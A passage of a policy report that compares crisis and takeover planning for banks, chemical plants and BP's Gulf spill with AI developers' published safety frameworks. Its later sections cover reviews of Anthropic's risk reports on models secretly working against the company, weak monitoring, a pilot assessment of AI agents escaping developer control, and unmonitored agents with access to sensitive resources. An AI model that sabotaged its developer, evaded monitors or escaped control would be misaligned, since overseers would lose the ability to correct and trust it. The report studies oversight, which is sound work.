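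The cabinet had also seen little of the planning. Officials had described several scenarios in detail and estimated their economic cost, but the finance ministry didn't share this work with the other ministers. They heard about the costs of each option on 18 March, the day before they might have had to choose one. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee thought the ministers could have had weeks to consider the decision if the finance ministry had shared the work. FINMA had kept foreign regulators better informed about its plan than the Swiss cabinet was about the alternatives.

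The plan was still useful because it gave the government something to fall back on, and FINMA believes it put pressure on Credit Suisse to accept the merger. On Sunday morning the bank was still rejecting UBS's terms, and officials warned its chair that the authorities would have to wind the bank up if it did not agree to the merger. Shareholders would have received nothing in a resolution, so they had good reason to take the CHF 3 billion.

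### What Switzerland has changed

FINMA responded by saying it would judge recovery plans more on whether a bank could carry them out in time, and would consider approving them less readily. Its own resolution plans would cover faster runs and more kinds of crisis, and it would practise them regularly with other authorities. Since January 2023 it has been able to demand extra capital or liquidity from a bank that isn't resolvable enough, whereas under the older system it could only reward banks for improving.

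In April 2024 the government announced a reform package that included more powers for FINMA and more robust resolution plans, according to Moneycab. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) asked for more that December, saying that the existing rules were not designed for a crisis of confidence and that emergency planning focused too heavily on Switzerland. The Federal Council (2024), the Swiss cabinet, replied that the committee's findings largely supported the measures it had already proposed. It rejected some of the committee's recommendations, but the upper house of parliament adopted all ten in March 2025, Moneycab reported. The permanent arrangement for emergency loans was still before parliament when the committee published its report.

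These measures mostly concern whether the people who need a plan can use it, which is where the Swiss system had been weakest. None of them changes whether the bank or the authorities draft the plan.

### Silicon Valley Bank UK

The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank was a separate company with its own capital, but the run on its American parent spread to it. On Friday 10 March 2023, the day US regulators closed the parent, the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the British bank into insolvency. It had planned to do this because it considered the British bank small and thought that none of its functions were critical to the financial system.

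In an insolvency, the deposit insurance scheme would have repaid each customer up to £85,000, and they would have had to wait for a liquidator to recover the rest. Many were young technology companies that kept far more than that in the bank and needed it to pay their staff. On Monday morning the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell the whole bank to HSBC for one pound. Customers kept access to all their money, and taxpayers paid nothing.

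The Bank of England was right to change course, because a buyer willing to protect every depositor was clearly better than insolvency. The weekend also cast doubt on the original plan. The bank mattered little to the British economy when measured by size, but it mattered much more to one industry, and an authority that looks mainly at a bank's share of national payments or deposits could easily underrate that importance.

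The bank's own staff would have known whose wages depended on it. They would also have had a reason to exaggerate its importance, because authorities are more likely to rescue a bank they think is too important to liquidate. Banks writing US living wills usually have the opposite incentive, to make their failure look harmless. An authority that asks a firm how much damage its failure would do has to allow for either bias.

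The UK later changed the law to make such sales easier. Since 2025 the Bank of England has been able to use money raised from the banking industry to recapitalise a small failing bank, so that it can sell the bank or run it for a while. A plan for a small bank can therefore depend less on finding a buyer like HSBC within a weekend.

### British banks must show their work

In the UK, as in the EU, the authority writes the resolution plan. The Bank of England chooses the strategy for each bank and would carry it out. But under its Resolvability Assessment Framework, the largest banks must also assess their own preparations, report the results to the Bank of England and publish a summary. The Bank of England then publishes its own view of each bank's preparations.

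The framework requires a bank to explain how, in a resolution, it would have enough money and loss-absorbing debt, keep operating while the authority restructured it, coordinate with the authorities, and communicate with customers and markets. The Bank of England can tell a bank to do more. Silicon Valley Bank UK was far too small to be covered.

In its first assessment, published in June 2022, the Bank of England concluded that a major British bank could fail while staying open, with shareholders and investors bearing the losses first. It also found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. In its second assessment, in August 2024, it reported further progress and identified more work for banks to do.

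The British framework resembles the EU's self-assessments, but publication gives banks an extra reason to be careful. If a bank describes itself as ready, the Bank of England can contradict it where the investors who hold its debt will see. The Bank of England also takes a risk, because if it praises a bank's preparations and the bank then fails badly, anyone can look up what it wrote. Outsiders still can't see the resolution plan, so they can compare the bank's assessment with the Bank of England's but can't check either against the plan.

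### Why authorities leave their own plans unused

The Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank UK cases weaken the argument that plans go unused because the wrong party wrote them. Swiss ministers would probably have feared the first bail-in of a global bank just as much if Credit Suisse had drafted the order. HSBC's offer would have been better than insolvency no matter who had planned the insolvency. In a crisis, an authority has to make a political decision, and it may sensibly prefer a buyer it couldn't have counted on when it wrote the plan.

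One gap in the Swiss planning does look like a drafting fault. FINMA had the power to transfer all or part of Credit Suisse to another company in a resolution, but it hadn't actively planned to do so. With such a plan, FINMA could in principle have cancelled the shares and then transferred the bank to UBS, so that Credit Suisse had a strong buyer and its shareholders took losses before its creditors. FINMA argues that the power was designed mainly for smaller banks and that using it would have created considerable legal uncertainty. The government would also still have needed an emergency decree to override UBS's shareholders. The Financial Stability Board nevertheless advises authorities to prepare more than one resolution tool, or a combination of them.

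There is little reason to think Credit Suisse would have filled this gap if it had written the plan. Its managers resisted preparing even an ordinary sale of the group, which would have left shareholders with something. They named other possible buyers only on 18 March, and BlackRock, the American investment company they proposed that day, declined.

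## Chemical plants and oil wells: emergency plans for firms that are dangerous and not insolvent

A government might take over an AI developer that was dangerous but solvent. Chemical and oil companies are a closer comparison than banks because they usually still have plenty of money when an accident happens. The EU divides the writing of their emergency plans between the company and a public authority. In the Gulf of Mexico, the US let oil companies write their own spill plans. BP had to use its plan in 2010.

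### The EU splits the plan at the fence

The EU's law on industrial accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The current version, Seveso III, covered 11,059 sites in 2022. About 43% hold enough dangerous material to count as "upper-tier", and these sites normally need two emergency plans. Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) requires a different party to write each plan.

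| | Internal plan | External plan |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The company that operates the site | A public authority |
| Covers | Measures inside the site | Measures outside it |
| Deadline | For a new site, a reasonable time before it opens | Two years after the company supplies the necessary information |
| Whom the author must consult | Staff, including long-term contractors | The public concerned |
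| Review and testing | At least every three years | At least every three years |

Suppose a chlorine tank leaks at a plant. The company's plan covers which valves its staff should shut and where they should gather, while the authority's plan covers which roads the police should close and what to tell residents. Each side writes about the people and equipment it controls. The company's plan must also name someone to deal with the authority, according to the European Union's annex on what the plans contain.

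But the authority still has to ask the company how much chlorine could escape. If the company answers ten tonnes and the tank holds fifty, the police will close the wrong roads. Under the deadlines, a company could also supply its information a few months before opening a plant, and the authority could then take most of two years to write its plan while the plant was running.

The company must act on its emergency plan as soon as it loses control of an event that could reasonably be expected to lead to a major accident, even if no accident has happened yet. The authority must act too if necessary. A takeover plan for an AI developer would need a similar trigger.

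The directive is less helpful for planning a takeover, because it assumes that the company will stay in charge of its own site. In a takeover, officials would have to go in and give the orders themselves, and an authority that had planned only for the area outside the site would not be ready to do that.

### How well the split works

Most authorities have written their plans, but many have been slow to test them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) found that an average of 96% of upper-tier sites had an external plan or a waiver between 2019 and 2022. But in 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of existing plans within the previous three years. They mostly blamed the pandemic, but some said they lacked staff or money, or hadn't received the input they needed.

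The pandemic can't be the whole explanation. An earlier Commission report, which the website Certifico reproduces, found that authorities had tested only 75% of external plans during 2012–14. It also counted 407 upper-tier sites without an external plan.

The companies' plans seem to have a better record. Earlier Commission assessments found no systematic shortcomings in them, according to a report on EU Monitor, so the Commission dropped the question from its survey for 2011–14. Its 2025 report covers the authorities' external plans but not the companies' internal ones. The companies therefore look better partly because the Commission kept asking about the authorities' failings after it stopped asking about theirs.

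Accident figures don't show how good either kind of plan is. The Commission counted 39 deaths inside the sites and one outside between 2019 and 2022. The single death outside could mean that the external plans worked or that few accidents spread beyond the sites. The Commission credits the directive with keeping major accidents rare, but that is more a claim about prevention than about emergency plans. In July 2026 it was still warning that "risks persist", citing a fire in Rouen in 2019 and an explosion in Leverkusen in 2021 (AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*).

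Seveso III also gives authorities a much stronger sanction than American bank regulators have used. Authorities must prohibit a site from operating if the company's measures to prevent or limit accidents are seriously deficient. Nine countries did so between 2019 and 2022, at 67 sites. A company that could lose its whole plant has a strong reason to fix the weaknesses that inspectors are likely to find and to hide the others. Authorities inspected about 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year and visited the rest at intervals based on risk.

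### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil began pouring from BP's Macondo well, about 5,000 feet below the surface. BP had a 582-page spill plan for the Gulf and a 52-page plan for the rig. The federal government had approved both in 2009, before BP drilled the well, according to an Associated Press analysis quoted in *Don't Try Contacting BP's Wildlife Expert* (Harper's, 2010). The regulator was the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS).

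The table compares BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) with the official figures in *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A*, published by BOEM, the federal bureau that now manages offshore leasing.

| | What BP planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from the well | At worst, 250,000 barrels a day | 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day |
| Size of the spill | Equipment for an "initial spill" of 250,000 barrels | About 4.9 million barrels over 87 days |
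| Collecting oil at sea | Skimming vessels rated at 491,721 barrels a day | Skimmers, booms and dispersants had limited effect |
| Stopping the flow | A team of technical experts | BP had to develop new equipment during the spill |

BP planned for a worst-case leak about four times the actual flow, but it overstated its ability to respond. On paper, its skimmers could collect oil about eight times as fast as the well released it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate, concluded in January 2011 that the response capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist".

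A careful reader could have found a problem beforehand. BP listed temporary storage for 299,066 barrels of recovered oil, which the worst-case flow would have filled in little more than a day unless crews kept emptying it. But the only proven way to stop such a blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months.

BP's most serious omission was how to stop the leak. PEER, a group that represents public employees, complained in a press release, *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, that the plan contained nothing on coping with a deepwater blowout. BP's separate exploration plan for the area named only one way to stop a blowout, a relief well. An honest drafter could have written that BP might be unable to stop a blowout for months, but regulators might then have asked why they should let it drill. Banks face the same difficulty if they conclude that their own bankruptcy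 would be a disaster.

The plan was of some use, because it prepared BP to call for help, which is the easier part of a response. More than 6,000 vessels and nearly 48,000 people took part, and BP's existing contracts with spill-response companies probably helped it assemble some of them quickly.

### Walruses and a dead expert

Some of the mistakes in BP's Gulf oil spill response plan were unrelated to engineering. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live near there. It also listed Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert to contact. Several phone numbers were wrong too, the Associated Press reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*.

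Anyone who knew the Gulf would have noticed the walruses, and one phone call would have revealed that Lutz was dead. The walrus error did no harm in itself, but if reviewers missed these errors or let them pass, it is hard to believe they examined the skimming figures closely.

Other large oil companies were about as careless as BP. In June 2010 a congressional committee compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. *Markey Holds Hearing with Top Oil CEOs* (2010), from Markey's office, reports that the five plans were 90% identical. Three of the other four plans also mentioned walruses, and two gave a phone number for the same dead expert.

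The five oil companies' plans were alike because one contractor, the Response Group, had written them all. Waxman (2010), in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, showed that BP and ExxonMobil had used the same sentence about assembling experts to stop a leak, changing only the company's name. Shell had a separate plan for controlling a well, but it relied on methods that had already failed at Macondo. The companies also depended on the same response contractors and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi, which two companies could not have used at once.

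ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the committee that his company's focus on safe operations would have prevented the accident. He may have been right, but that did not answer the question of what ExxonMobil would do if prevention failed.

The shared contractor weakens the usual argument for letting a firm write its own plan, which is that the firm knows most about itself. BP's engineers understood the Macondo well, but BP submitted a plan that could have come from any of its competitors. The plan had the disadvantages of being written by both an interested party and an outsider. Making a company responsible for its plan doesn't ensure that the people who know its equipment will write it.

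### What the inquiries blamed

The National Commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two of its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It blamed both the government and the industry for failures in the response. The law required officials to direct the effort, but at first they lacked the expertise and capacity to oversee BP's attempts to control the well.

The MMS was the only agency responsible for understanding deepwater wells, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. It had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's work there. One of them compared the job to standing in a hurricane, according to a commission staff paper quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010).

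So having the MMS write the plan would probably not have helped much. The MMS had already supplied the formulas BP used for its worst case and the model BP used to predict where oil would come ashore. It would have had to ask BP how to stop the well, and BP's only tested method was a relief well.

The government gained expertise as scientists from the Energy Department, the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey joined the effort, and officials could then make BP consider what might go wrong and justify its choices. Experts from other oil companies also helped, although nobody resolved the worries about conflicts of interest and trade secrets. The spill lasted 87 days, which gave officials time to find these people. A government taking over an AI developer to stop an imminent theft of its model weights might have only a few hours.

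After the spill, the agency that replaced the MMS required companies to show that they could obtain and deploy equipment to contain a seabed blowout. The National Commission proposed that companies also write a detailed plan for stopping a leak and analyse whether their equipment would fit each well. Under its proposal, the public could comment on the plans before the Interior Department, the Coast Guard and two environmental agencies decided whether to approve them. Louisiana fishermen would surely have noticed that plans for the Gulf listed walruses, which do not live there.

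Under all of these proposals, the companies would still write the plans. The National Commission evidently thought the larger faults were that regulators had approved plans without checking them and that nobody had built the equipment.

### Plans written to reassure

Waxman said that the five plans looked reassuring but were "just paper exercises". The sociologist Lee Clarke had already called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke argued that organisations can plan realistically for events they have experience of. When they know very little about a possible disaster, they may still need to convince regulators or the public that they have it under control, so they write a plan whose main use is to persuade. Planners often treat the disaster as a larger version of something familiar, such as a small oil spill. Clarke did not think they were usually lying, because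 planners can come to believe what they have written.

BP's plan fits this description well. It helped BP get permission to drill, but it offered little guidance on the one problem nobody had solved. The theory also explains why the other companies' plans had the same faults, which would be harder to explain if BP had simply been dishonest.

Clarke's argument is not mainly about companies. One of the book's cases is the US government's planning for nuclear war, which included evacuating cities before a Soviet attack. The officials who wrote those plans had no shareholders to protect, but nobody had ever evacuated a country's cities under threat of nuclear attack, and the government wanted people to believe they could survive an attack.

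The government's own spill planning had similar weaknesses. Its National Contingency Plan allowed officials to declare a "Spill of National Significance", which they did on 29 April 2010, according to the US Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*. The declaration let the government appoint a national commander but triggered no other procedures. State and local politicians did not know the plans for their areas and set up competing efforts. Officials also lacked enough research on the long-term effects of dispersant when they had to decide whether to use huge amounts of it.

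Another of Clarke's cases shows that an authority can be freer than a firm to admit that no plan would work. In the 1980s a utility needed an evacuation plan before it could operate its Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The local government, Suffolk County, concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part. The utility then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. The county could admit that evacuation wouldn't work because it didn't need the plant to open. A government that depends on an industry for revenue or military strength is less free to make such an admission.

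### What makes a plan more than reassurance

Seveso III provides some protection against fantasy documents, whoever writes the plan. Industrial accidents are common enough for planners to learn from them. The EU's database lists 62 major accidents for 2019–22, and the directive requires each review to take account of new knowledge about how to respond. The people who would have to act must also test the plan, and it is hard to persuade fire crews that an exercise succeeded if they took part in it and saw it fail.

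An authority can also decide that a site needs no external plan, if it gives its reasons. The usual reason is that an accident would not reach beyond the site. Officials therefore don't have to write a plan just to satisfy the law. This exemption doesn't cover a case like Suffolk County's, where the danger was real and no plan seemed likely to work.

These protections depend on the effort put into them. The authorities that had not tested a fifth of their plans could not know which of those plans would work. The oil industry also discovered that frequent experience of small accidents does not prepare anyone for a very large one.

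A takeover plan for an AI developer would rest on less experience than any of these. No government has carried out such a takeover, and officials would be under pressure to show that they could control a frightening technology. They could easily write "secure the model weights and suspend operations" without knowing who could do either. A company might write the same sentence to satisfy a regulator. Either way, the quickest test would be an exercise in which the named staff try to carry out the instruction while someone from outside the drafting team watches.

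## What AI developers already write about themselves

No AI developer is known to have written a takeover plan, but many have published safety frameworks, which describe how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. These frameworks are the industry's closest equivalent to living wills, because each company describes its own dangers and how it would control them. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

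### How a framework works

Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company thinks a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. The ninth version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

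Another threshold concerns models that do AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind its models by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

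The company then has to work out whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic used to commit to particular tests, but in October 2024 it began asking its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms. An argument can draw on more evidence than a test score, but it is harder for an outsider to repeat.

Anthropic promises safeguards for each threshold. For weapons, it promises filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use a model without the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls that make the model weights harder to steal.

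Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts also write a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the report's assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already impose.

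Anthropic does all four jobs involved in a plan: it supplies the facts, drafts the text, judges whether its precautions are adequate, and carries them out. A US bank also drafts its own living will, but two agencies can find the plan deficient.

### What the law requires

California and the EU already have rules about frameworks, and New York's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the research organisation GovAI, all three sets of rules built on the companies' voluntary documents (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

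| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who reviews it | Nobody has to, but the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Can the reviewer reject it? | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model |
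| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force | The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of the risks from internal use. No official has to approve the framework before the company releases a model.

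AI developers must comply with the EU's AI Act. They can show that they meet its requirements by signing the voluntary Code and giving the AI Office their framework, or in some other way. Under the Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's limit for each violation is the same for companies of any size.

A million-dollar fine is very little to a frontier developer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, says Anthropic has computing deals worth $500 billion. The design of the fine may matter more than its size. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

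Anthropic covers legal requirements that differ from its main policy in separate documents, such as the "Frontier Compliance Framework" it published in December 2025. Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than the main policy and contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company can have honest reasons to keep its legal obligations separate from its ambitions, but readers may then mistake the fuller document for the one a state could enforce.

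### Nobody has written the handover

Anthropic does not explain in its framework how control would pass to a government, or how the company would keep operating without its managers. No other developer appears to have published such a plan. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern themselves, none of which covers a handover. The three sets of rules don't call for a handover plan either.

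A safety framework is closer to a bank's recovery plan than to its living will, because the managers stay in charge throughout. If a government removed Anthropic's chief executive, it would also remove one of the two people who make the final decisions under the company's framework. Another weakness of recovery plans is that managers can decline to use them, as Credit Suisse's did.

Some of what Anthropic promises would still help an official who had to take over. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also recommends that developers of the most capable models restrict what every insider can do, including the chief executive. But an official who had only the framework wouldn't know who could open those logs, where the weights were, which engineers could shut down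 a computing cluster, or which customers would then lose a service they depended on.

A developer would be right to leave most of those details out of a public document. Banks put such details in the confidential part of a living will, but no law requires AI developers to write an equivalent.

### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, have made the most detailed comparison of how well developers write these documents. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

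| | Best company | Median | Score for adopting every leading practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. The right-hand column combines the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its competitors' best commitments would score 54%, three times the median, so most developers could write a much better framework without inventing anything.

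The scores are low partly because they compare the companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The specific gaps are more informative. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Precise commitments in these areas would constrain the companies most.

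SaferAI scored the documents, not what companies do, so a developer that promised a great deal and ignored it could outscore one with good practices and a thin framework. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

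The study also reports that the draft framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a model whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. The sequence doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but a bank can't delete the standard that its living will has to meet. xAI also released Grok 4 without the document of test results that its framework had promised.

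Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help outsiders hold the companies to account.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite, which dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

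Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. It argued that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company should not lock itself into commitments in advance.

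Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all of its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, and it would decide this itself.

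The argument about competitors is serious and may well be correct, since a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before anyone had learned whether it would keep it. Anyone who relied on the pause in the 2023 framework would have been relying on a sentence that the company's own board could remove. Even a company acting in good faith will reconsider a voluntary commitment as it becomes harder to keep, so a government that needed to know what a developer would do in an emergency could not treat the text as settled.

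Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in the framework, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough. Anthropic would still write its own case under that arrangement.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to filling that role. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

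Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was far more elaborate. It based its case about the danger of a model secretly working against the company on eight claims. For example, it argued that Anthropic's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude was one of the models whose safety was in question.

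Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion could become false as its models improve while its argument stays much the same.

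The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. But the omission made the company look better to anyone who read only the public version.

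Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report itself to work from. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. Anthropic deserves credit for that restraint, but it is a weak basis for a system, because the next company to receive a harsh review might use its veto.

METR got much deeper access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google,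 Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

In November METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A week before 15 July, Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold for automated research. It clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up the work but other factors keep the overall pace of progress steady.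 Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. The clarification may be sensible, but a bank that disagrees with its examiners about a deficiency cannot change the definition of a deficiency.

The threshold also affects outside review, which is compulsory only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it and when the company's redactions leave out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic has so far invited more scrutiny than its rules require. If it had not, no regulator would have made METR's criticisms public.

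### The developers' case

The best argument for letting developers write these documents is that nobody else could keep them up to date. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between late February and early July 2026, while its models, tests and monitoring also changed. An official who described the company in March would have needed to start again by summer.

Developers also disclose things that an outsider would not have known to ask about. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's admission in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had been switched off for eleven months in conversations with its contractors, about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not noticed this earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it revised its February verdict on those weapons to a less reassuring one.

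The episode supports the developers' argument, because the company found the gap and published it. It also shows the argument's limit, because in February Anthropic's experts had assessed the risk honestly, as far as anyone knows, and still got a basic fact about their own systems wrong. An inspector who asked for proof that the filters were running on every route into the model might have found the gap months sooner.

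Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of Anthropic, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed much that it had no obligation to disclose. The admissions he lists include a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A developer that expected such admissions to lead to a takeover, or even a large fine, would have a strong reason to stop making them.

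Publishing commitments gives outsiders some power. Because xAI and Anthropic had published their earlier texts, critics could see that xAI had removed its thresholds and that Anthropic had dropped its pause. Anthropic also posts marked-up copies showing the changes between most versions, although it lists none for the February 2026 rewrite, which it explained in a separate announcement. When one company publishes a detailed commitment, its competitors find it harder to claim that such a commitment is impractical.

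The more precisely a company writes about itself, the more outsiders can do with the text. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers don't make structured, standardised safety claims that others could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Bank authorities dealt with an easier version of this problem by sending every bank the same templates. An AI regulator could already do that for plain facts, such as who can copy the weights or which systems run without monitoring. It could not yet write a template for whether a model is trustworthy, so it would have to read the developer's argument and find people able to dispute it.

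## When the firm's knowledge outweighs its bias

In every case so far, the firm supplied most of the facts, whoever then wrote the plan.

| Plan | Facts | Drafting | Judging | Carrying out | Tested beforehand? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living wills of the eight largest US groups | The banks | The banks | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Managers under a bankruptcy court, or the FDIC | In part | No, none of the eight has failed |
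| Silicon Valley Bank's US plan | The bank | The bank | The FDIC, which hadn't finished | The FDIC | Unclear | No |
| Banco Popular's resolution plan | The bank and its supervisors | The Single Resolution Board | The same Board | The Board and the Spanish authority | Unclear | Only in part |
| Credit Suisse's recovery plan | The bank | The bank | FINMA | The bank's managers | Unclear | Late and in part |
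| Credit Suisse's global resolution plan | The bank | FINMA | FINMA | FINMA, with government-backed loans | Yes, four months earlier | No, but it served as a fallback |
| Insolvency plan for Silicon Valley Bank UK | The bank | The Bank of England | The Bank of England | The Bank of England and a liquidator | Unclear | No |
| BP's Gulf spill plan | BP, using its regulator's formulas | BP's contractor | The Minerals Management Service | BP, under federal direction | Unclear | Yes, and it fell far short |
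| External plans for EU chemical sites | The company | A public authority | The authority, in its own reviews | Emergency services | 79% within three years | No figures |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic | In part | Yes, but not for a takeover |

In all four bank crises, officials departed from the resolution plan, whether the bank or the authority had written it. The table supports few other conclusions about authorship because it has only a handful of cases, and no firm went through the same crisis twice with a different plan author. The crises were also very different. FINMA had five months to prepare a resolution of Credit Suisse, while the FDIC had one day to prepare for Silicon Valley Bank. FINMA's plan may have been readier because of the extra time rather than because of who wrote it.

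Use is also a poor measure of a plan's quality. BP used a bad plan, and Swiss ministers benefited from having one they never carried out. A plan that helped keep a firm out of trouble wouldn't appear in the table.

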